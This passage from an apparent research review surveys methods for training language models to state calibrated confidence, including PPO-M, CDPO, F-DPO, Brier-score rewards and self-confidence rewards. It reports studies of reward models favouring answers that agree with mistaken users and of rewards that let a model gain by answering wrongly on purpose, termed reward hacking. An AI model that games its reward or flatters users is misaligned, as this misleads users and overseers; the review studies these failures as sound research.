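The third row is the best evidence that a biased reward model makes the tuned model overconfident. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts didn't include requests for confidence ratings, so ratings had little chance of being rewarded. In the third row, some prompts included these requests and the original reward model scored the responses. Calibration was worse than after ordinary PPO, and AUROC fell almost to 0.5. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, average confidence was about 95% after ordinary PPO and almost 100% in the third row.

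The same estimate gives about 92% after PPO-M and 87% after PPO-C. Both fixes therefore lowered the ratings, but neither made the ratings much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school maths without step-by-step reasoning, the PPO-C model was right only 10% of the time, but its stated confidence was still about 91%.

Leng and colleagues' AUROC results are mixed, although they say both methods consistently raise it. For Mistral-7B, also answering directly, PPO-M cut the average ECE from 0.401 to 0.327 but lowered AUROC from 0.540 to 0.516. When the model reasoned first, PPO-M raised AUROC from 0.523 to 0.597 on maths and from 0.579 to 0.658 on science.

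Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C reduced general ability much. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, Llama3-8B got 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 in PPO-C improved calibration but lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87. Combining the two methods didn't improve on using either alone.

The DPO version, CDPO, improved the ranking more. It adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss, with DPO's log-ratio reward in place of the reward model's score. On a Mistral-7B model already tuned with DPO, it reduced the average ECE on direct answers from 0.395 to 0.264 and raised AUROC from 0.553 to 0.609, with accuracy at about 56%. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reduced the ECE to 0.325, so about half of that improvement came from the data. But it didn't raise AUROC, which suggests that the confidence terms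 caused the better ranking. On Llama3-8B, CDPO raised AUROC from 0.532 to 0.579.

CDPO may rank better because its loss acts directly on the model that states the confidence. To give high confidence to chosen answers and low confidence to rejected ones, that model has to tell them apart itself. In PPO-M, a separate reward model does this, and the tuned model only learns to predict its scores.

### When the reward model is wrong

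All three methods match stated confidence to preferences, which reflect truth only as far as the raters or the reward model can judge it. The training pairs for PPO-M and CDPO came from twelve public datasets on chat, coding, maths and safety, where an answer can lose because it is less helpful or less safe. Leng and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they found that some maths pairs contained two answers with the same solution. They therefore kept only pairs with a large score difference where a dataset provided scores.

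Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and learns to state high confidence exactly when the reward model scores its answer as right. If the reward model scores 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones as right, the confident answers are right 86% of the time and the rest are right 27% of the time. On questions where the reward model is no better than chance, both groups are right 60% of the time, so the stated confidence is uninformative. On maths problems, the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested picked a right answer over a wrong one 75% to 85% of the time. There is no comparable figure for questions whose answers no one can check.

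A reward model can also favour a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise judge correctly. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction from the activations had worked for hedging, but here it couldn't reduce the problem without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses. PPO-C would make the problem worse, because an answer that scored above average for agreeing with a mistaken user would also earn a bonus for stating high confidence.

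Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to agree with users damages its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. Words expressing certainty increased the reward by up to 0.5. After 750 training steps, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

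The difference from the original model is well within what chance could produce ($p=0.38$), so this is not the collapse that the paper's title describes. Accuracy was almost the same, at 54.9% against 55.6%. A correction fitted on 200 labelled questions reduced the agreeable model's ECE to 0.042, lower than the original model's 0.060 after the same correction.

The result doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless, either. Training was short, and the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled replies before training, so its behavior may have been hard to change. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, while the training rewarded confident wording. A model could learn to sound certain without much change in those probabilities, and this test would not detect that.

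## Training with correct labels

A trainer who knows which answers are right doesn't have to rely on a reward model's judgement. Training with correct labels can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate, but generally only when the reward depends on the confidence as well as the answer. It is less clear whether the model then bases its confidence on its own uncertainty or on what it has learned about which kinds of question are hard.

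### Sorting preference pairs by truth

One use of the labels is to correct the preference data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer in a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs as factual or hallucinated, and a language model also rewrote correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. The final data set had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them only the preferred answer was factual, in 15,000 both were, and in 10,000 neither was.

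F-DPO makes two changes to DPO. If the original preference favoured a hallucinated answer over a factual one, it swaps the two. It also subtracts a constant $\lambda$ from the margin $\Delta$ of every pair in which only the preferred answer is factual:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta-\lambda)\bigr)$$

The main experiments used $\lambda=100$. At $\beta=0.1$, this constant almost doubles the initial slope of the DPO loss, to nearly 0.10, and keeps the slope near that value until the margin approaches 100. Huang and colleagues proposed the opposite, a cap, to stop DPO from making models overconfident.

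Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models on held-out prompts. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
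| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO outperformed standard DPO on all seven and left only Gemma-2-2B worse than before training. Most of the gain usually came from the constant. On Qwen3-8B, swapping labels alone lowered the rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the constant alone lowered it to 15.0%.

The gains are less certain outside these prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, and the other models changed little. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B chose the true option 58.5% of the time, up from 50.0%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, and its factuality scores reflected more than factual accuracy. It gave 1 out of 10 to a reply that went along with a request to help break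 encryption and 9 to a reply that declined.

Chaduvula and colleagues didn't measure confidence. They told GPT-4o-mini to label vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, which may discourage abstention because "I don't know" could easily count as incomplete.

### Changing only the stated confidence

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, applied DPO to a model's confidence. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to plan long answers as a list of separate claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model first learned this format from 2,987 examples, and a round of reinforcement learning then rewarded relevant, checkable claims.

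For the DPO stage, the model wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and a program checked every claim against retrieved evidence. For each prompt, the answer with the worst Brier score became the rejected answer. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then created the preferred answer by rewriting the rejected answer's confidences and the reasoning behind them, without changing its claims. Supported claims got a confidence above 0.8, unclear ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct claims without updating the confidence tokens.

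The table shows results for FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, and for biographies. The first row uses confidence derived from the original model's token probabilities, and the other rows use stated confidence.

| Stage | FactBench AUROC | FactBench ECE | Biography AUROC | Biography ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.691 | 0.124 |
| Before DPO | 0.605 | 0.157 | 0.618 | 0.438 |
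| After DPO | 0.648 | 0.159 | 0.688 | 0.195 |
| After the final round | 0.667 | 0.136 | 0.676 | 0.189 |

DPO improved the ranking of claims in both tests. It more than halved the ECE on biographies but left it unchanged on FactBench. On biographies, the original model's token probabilities were still slightly better at ranking claims and better calibrated. Liu and Wang attribute this to the original model's low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. That could explain its low ECE but not its AUROC.

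DPO may improve ranking more than calibration because the rewritten confidences depend on whether each claim is right rather than how likely it is to be right. For a type of claim that is right 60% of the time, ideal training at the experiment's setting of $\beta=0.3$ would multiply the odds of stating high confidence by about 3.9.

Liu and Wang also tried GRPO with a Brier score in the reward. When they trained only the confidence this way, the ECE on FactBench fell to 0.136, but the AUROC stayed at 0.602. When they trained claims and confidence together, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9. They explain that GRPO compares whole answers, which differ more in how many claims are right than in how well the confidences match the claims' correctness.

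The finished system drops claims with a stated confidence below 0.8 before writing its answer. This filtering may partly explain why the share of correct claims on FactBench rose from 78.1% to 82.5% in the DPO stage, which was meant to change only the stated confidence.

### When only correctness earns a reward

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correctness alone. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

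Whether this made calibration worse depends on the measure. On five maths tests, average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, so the ECE of the output probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 despite the higher confidence. But the ranking got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749 for output probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. Ma and colleagues emphasise a different measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, this measure can't exceed the ECE, but the figure after training does, so that figure is hard to interpret.

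Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, offer an explanation for the poorer ranking. They measure confidence as $\ell$, the average log-probability per token. GRPO pushes every right answer up and every wrong answer down with a force that doesn't depend on $\ell$, so it puts no extra effort into pairs that the model orders wrongly. Their method, CAPO, instead weights each pair of a right and a wrong answer by

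$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\ell_{\text{right}}-\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{\tau}\right)$$

With $\tau=0.5$, the weight is 0.60 if the wrong answer leads by 0.2 and 0.40 if the right answer does. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.79 with this method and 0.54 with GRPO. It was also at least as accurate with this method as with GRPO. When the model could abstain on its least confident answers, a larger share of its remaining answers was correct than with GRPO at the same abstention rate.

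CAPO ignores wrong answers to which the original model assigned very high probability, because Wang and colleagues think the reasoning in those answers is probably nearly right. But some of these answers may be the model's most confident errors, and the training does nothing to correct them.

### Combining correctness with the Brier score

A reward can also include the confidence that the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and state a confidence $q$. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

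$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating $q=p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model should also give the answer it considers most likely.

The table uses the gymnastics question again, with a probability of 60% for Finland and 30% for Switzerland. It compares the expected rewards with those from the Brier score alone and from two variants, one that doubles the Brier term and one that replaces it with the logarithmic score.

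| Answer and stated confidence | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Finland, 95% | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.63 |
| Switzerland, 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Brier score alone, a model scores best by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. Adding one point for correctness makes answering "Finland" with 60% confidence the best response. One point isn't enough with the logarithmic score, because the expected penalty for uncertainty is larger.

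Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions before training. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths. For the classifier row, they trained a second copy of the base model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

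| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error there but left an ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets, which is still large. The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. Giving that instruction to the correctness-only model reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the instruction.

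A model trained on maths with the combined reward reached 72.7% accuracy on maths tests, against 72.9% with the correctness reward alone, and its ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. First training the model to imitate 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Let a right answer with stated confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$. Honesty and best effort are both optimal policies exactly when

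$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

The equation makes the rule proper, and the last condition means that at zero confidence a right answer scores at least as high as a wrong one. If the Brier term has weight $k$, then $f(0)=1-k$ and $g(0)=0$, so $k$ must be at most 1.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards that meet these conditions and others that don't. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which they removed two paragraphs at random.

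| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the faulty rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, where the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one maths dataset, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty with either faulty reward. On another, doubling the Brier term made almost no difference, so a faulty incentive doesn't always change the model's behavior.

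Tan and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, but answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is also an honest abstention. Doubling the Brier term makes it better to abstain whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, the same threshold that subtracting one point for each error would set. A designer might want that threshold, but the trained model didn't follow it reliably, since it also gave up on maths problems that it could often have solved.

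A proper reward can also penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. One such reward gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so a wrong answer at 95% confidence scores −2.05, compared with −0.90 under correctness plus Brier. Such rewards generally produced less overconfident models. But on the maths dataset where the faulty rewards had failed, training with this one reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, even though it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

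### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration pulls an overconfident model in conflicting directions during training, even if both goals are compatible at the optimum. In their tests, Qwen3-8B trained with correctness plus Brier scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, while the version trained with correctness alone scored 40.0% when it also stated its confidence. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Averaged over all five maths tests, the gap was 0.9 percentage points, about the same as Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA.

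Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for matching a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the model's eight sampled answers to the question that are right. If five of the eight are right and both parts have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. Including the share makes the target less noisy, while including the answer's own correctness encourages the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

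DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.4% and 0.372 when training rewarded only correctness and the model stated its confidence. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute difference from the target instead of the squared one. In the example, a model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would score best by always stating 81%, although it is right only 62.5% of the time.

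### Matching stated confidence to sampling agreement

Each of these rewards compares confidence with the truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) also compares it with agreement among the model's own samples. The model attaches a confidence to every sentence, and the reward is higher when that confidence is close to the share of other samples that support the sentence. The reward also depends on correctness, calibration against the truth and format.

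The metacognitive feedback is a further step. The model predicts what share of its stated confidences will match its sampling agreement, $F_{\text{pred}}$, and the trainer compares this with the actual share, $F_{\text{true}}$:

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{true}})^2$$

If an answer's confidences match better than average for its group, the training multiplies the matching part of the learning signal by $1+Z$. Suppose four of five sentences match. A prediction of 0.8 gives a factor of 2, and a prediction of 0.3 still gives 1.75. So the method gives matching more weight than ordinary reinforcement learning does, even when the model judges itself badly.

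Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including maths and other subjects. They scored the match from 0 to 1, with 1 being perfect:

| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered its scores on most of the other datasets, in one case from 0.54 to 0.20. With metacognitive feedback, the model scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets. Training on maths, hallucination detection or unanswerable questions instead of PopQA gave average scores of 0.80 or 0.81.

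A model's stated confidence can match the agreement among its samples and still be inaccurate. If all samples repeat the same error, the matching confidence is 100%. Llama's stated confidence followed its sampling agreement more closely with metacognitive feedback than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but that agreement predicted correctness less well. The agreement's Brier score against the truth was 0.26 with metacognitive feedback and 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning, where lower is better.

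### Self-knowledge or surface cues

A model can become well calibrated without reading its own uncertainty. On the altered HotpotQA questions, it could lower its confidence whenever a relevant paragraph was missing. In trivia, it could learn that questions about obscure people are hard. Rules like these should work less well on new subjects, so transfer is a useful test of whether the model is reading its own uncertainty.

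Damani and colleagues' model passes this test in part. Its AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets, most of which have no missing paragraphs to detect. The separate classifier, which can't read the answering model's activations, fell from 0.66 on HotpotQA to 0.58 on the others. This suggests that the model uses information that an outside observer lacks. But the two were also trained differently, and the classifier did better than the model on familiar maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

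Liu and colleagues' results across ten datasets are the strongest evidence of transfer for sampling agreement. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result from a pre-registered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its sampling agreement, and the method worked only after a later, unplanned change. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to state their confidence also reason for longer and check their work more when that confidence is low, even on unfamiliar tasks. But hard questions could cause both the low confidence and the longer reasoning.

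Another test is whether confidence depends on the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Seo and colleagues that traces overconfidence partly to confidence estimates that don't depend on the answer. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate claims for each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total confidence tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong, although a model that recognized it didn't know the answer would have rejected most of the claims. Training with the combined reward helps. After this training, Damani and colleagues found totals close to 100% on HotpotQA, but still above 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

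Wang and colleagues calculated their AUROC by comparing several answers to the same question, so the rise from 0.54 to 0.79 on AIME 2025 can't come from recognising hard problems. It could still come from features of the written solutions, such as awkward or confused reasoning. And a model that can pick out its best attempt at a problem may not know whether that attempt is right.

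## Training on the model's own confidence

Training with correct labels requires someone who knows the answers. When nobody does, a trainer can reward whichever answer the model is surer of, on the assumption that surer answers are more often right. This has made models trained with DPO more accurate in long texts, and models trained with reinforcement learning more accurate on maths problems. But it also strengthens confident errors, and long training runs on large sets of problems usually end with accuracy collapsing.

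### Preferring the text with the surer facts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran the first clear test with DPO in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, aiming to reduce errors in short biographies and medical answers. A text's overall probability depends heavily on its wording, so they measured confidence in each claim separately. GPT-3.5 split each text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello", and turned each into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" (The vaguer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" would also allow "basketball", which would make the model look unsure about the cello.) Llama-1-7B then answered each question 20 times. The confidence for a claim was the share of answers in the largest agreeing group, and the text's score was the average over all its claims.

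The training set had ten biographies for each of 296 people. Comparing every two biographies of the same person gave about 13,300 pairs, and the biography with the higher score in each pair was the preferred answer. The medical set was about as large. For comparison, Tian and colleagues built a second set of pairs by checking each claim against Wikipedia. The table shows the average number of right and wrong facts per text on people and medical conditions left out of training.

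| Model and training | Biographies: right | Wrong | Share right | Medical: right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% | 10.8 | 6.3 | 63.0% |
| Llama-1, confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% | 12.3 | 6.9 | 64.2% |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% | 10.9 | 4.5 | 70.7% |
| Llama-2, SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2, confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |
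| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |

Training Llama-2 on its own confidence improved the accuracy of its biographies about three quarters as much as training with Wikipedia did. But it also removed almost one correct fact per biography, while training with Wikipedia added almost five. Training Llama-1 on its own confidence hardly improved the accuracy of its medical answers, and they contained more errors than before because they included more claims.

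Scoring a response by the average confidence of its claims favors leaving out doubtful ones. If a biography makes three claims at 90% confidence and one at 40%, its score is 77.5%, and dropping the doubtful claim raises it to 90%. Training on fact-checking scores can have the same side effect. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) used DPO on pairs ranked by an automated fact-checker and found that the model learned to write much shorter answers, because the more factual answers tended to be shorter.

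The experiment also relied on models other than the one being trained. All the confidence samples came from a frozen copy of Llama-1, even when the model in training was Llama-2, and GPT-3.5, a stronger model, extracted the claims. In a version without GPT-3.5, a program picked out the names in each text and Llama-1 resampled them. In the resulting biographies, 69.3% of the facts were correct, compared with 84.0% when GPT-3.5 extracted the claims.

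Another weakness is that the score depends only on the size of the largest group, not on which answer that group gives. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist and all 20 samples answer "cello", the false claim gets a confidence of 100%. The training therefore favours texts about subjects on which Llama-1 answers consistently, whether or not those answers match the text.

### Successors and a reproduction

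Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, fixed that weakness without using GPT-3.5. They had a model write 30 answers to the same prompt, treated each sentence as one fact, and used a small language model to group sentences with similar meanings. An answer gained one point for each sentence that shared a group with at least one other sentence, and lost one point for each sentence that was alone in its group. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a DPO pair.

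The table shows their results on biographies. The last two columns are approximate because each is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were right or wrong.

| Model | Share right | Claims | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 55.9% | 61.0 | 34 | 27 |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 58.0% | 68.0 | 39 | 29 |
| Phi-3-mini, before | 41.7% | 88.4 | 37 | 52 |
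| Phi-3-mini, one round | 51.8% | 67.1 | 35 | 32 |
| Phi-3-mini, two rounds | 48.2% | 80.5 | 39 | 42 |

Phi-3-mini improved mainly by leaving out claims that were wrong. Training it to prefer the shortest text gave only 42.8%, with about 11 claims per text, so brevity can't be the whole explanation. Sampling more cautiously didn't have the same effect either, as the untrained model never got above 43.2% at any of six temperature settings.

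For the second round, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with the model they had already trained. The model became more confident, in that its texts were more consistent with one another, but less accurate. The researchers attributed this to overfitting. The model was still more accurate than before any training.

A recent reproduction gives reason for caution about gains of this size. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five later methods and compared the resulting models on four common tests. None was substantially more factual than the original model. One of the five methods was FactAlign, the method with outside fact-checking that Chen and colleagues had beaten in three of four comparisons.

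FAITH, another of the five, uses uncertainty signals (sampling agreement and semantic entropy) to estimate whether the model knows an answer. It writes this estimate into the prompt and uses PPO to reward the model for acting on it. The retrained version never abstained on SimpleQA, although the untrained model abstained on 81% of the questions. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 17.0%. Amatya and colleagues trace the failure to training targets and a reward that favoured one-word answers, so the failure is weak evidence about the signals themselves.

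They trained each method only once, often for less time than in the original papers, and didn't test the methods of Tian and colleagues or Chen and colleagues. They also found that the choice of evidence affected scores more than the choice of method. Checking each biography against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points.

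### Confidence as a reward

In 2025 several groups used a model's own confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, mostly on maths. A reward computed from the model's confidence or self-agreement, with no outside check, is called an intrinsic reward. The simplest is majority voting, in which the model solves a problem several times and each solution that ends in the most common answer gets one point.

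Two other methods look at the probabilities of the tokens. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed Intuitor, which rewards what they call self-certainty. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy. For a solution of $T$ tokens, the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{certainty}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[U\,\|\,p_t\bigr],\qquad r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

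where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $H$ is its entropy and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Both rewards are lowest when the model considers all tokens equally likely, and both rise as it concentrates its probability on a few.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 7,500 competition maths problems, changing only the reward. GSM8K tests grade-school maths, MATH500 tests competition maths, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

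| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Training with voting did as well on maths as training with correct answers, and training with self-certainty came close while also improving programming. The model learned faster with self-certainty at first, scoring 81.1% on GSM8K after ten updates, compared with 75.8% with correct answers. By the end of training, the self-certainty score had fallen to 79.2%.

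Some of these gains come from learning to answer in the right format. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested for this by training other copies of their models with a reward for correct formatting alone. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.0% before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with the entropy reward.

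However, they trained the model on the same 30 problems, without the answers. On GSM8K, their only benchmark with separate training and test problems, the entropy reward beat the format reward for only three of six models. Even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.8%. Self-certainty raised it to 55.5%, voting to 55.9% and low entropy to 57.7%, so rewards with no information about confidence produced about a third of the best method's gain.

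The rest probably comes from answers the model already favoured. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model's most common answer to a grade-school problem is almost always right. The model can therefore improve a great deal just by giving that answer more often.

### How voting enlarges the most common answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does to a model's probabilities. Let $p$ be the share of the model's solutions that end in its most common answer. These earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. By the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the best possible update multiplies the probability of the rewarded solutions by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone and rescales the total to one. The new share is

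$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},\qquad\text{or in odds,}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the most common answer has a 40% share and $\beta=1$. The first full update raises that share to 64%, since $0.4\times2.718=1.087$ and $1.087/(1.087+0.6)\approx0.64$. If each later update starts from the previous updated model, the second raises the share to 83% and the third to 93%.

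The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If the most common answer is right, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30% probability, the right answer falls to 3.5%. Either way, nearly all samples now give the same answer, so disagreement among them can no longer warn of a possible error.

He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's share approaches 100% if that answer stays the same and its share keeps growing. They give a geometric rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$, but this rate assumes full updates. Actual training moves only part of the way each time, so it is slower. The derivation also penalizes distance from the latest model. If it always penalized distance from the original model instead, the share in the example would stop at 64%. In practice the penalty is often weak. Zhao and colleagues, for example,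 used $\beta=0.005$ in their main experiments. He and colleagues extend the analysis to self-certainty, entropy and other intrinsic rewards, all of which sharpen the preferences the model starts with.

Sharpening explains why accuracy rises, but not why it later collapses. Suppose 45% of a model's sampled answers are right, but its most common answer is right on 60% of the questions. If training made the model always give the answer that was initially most common, accuracy would rise to 60% and stay there. For accuracy to fall below 45%, the most common answer must change from right to wrong on some questions, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen. This is possible because the model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that reinforces a bad habit on one question can affect its answers to others.

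### The rise and the fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with voting and once with correct answers. Early on, the voting model matched or beat the model trained with correct answers on three competition tests. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples for five intrinsic rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

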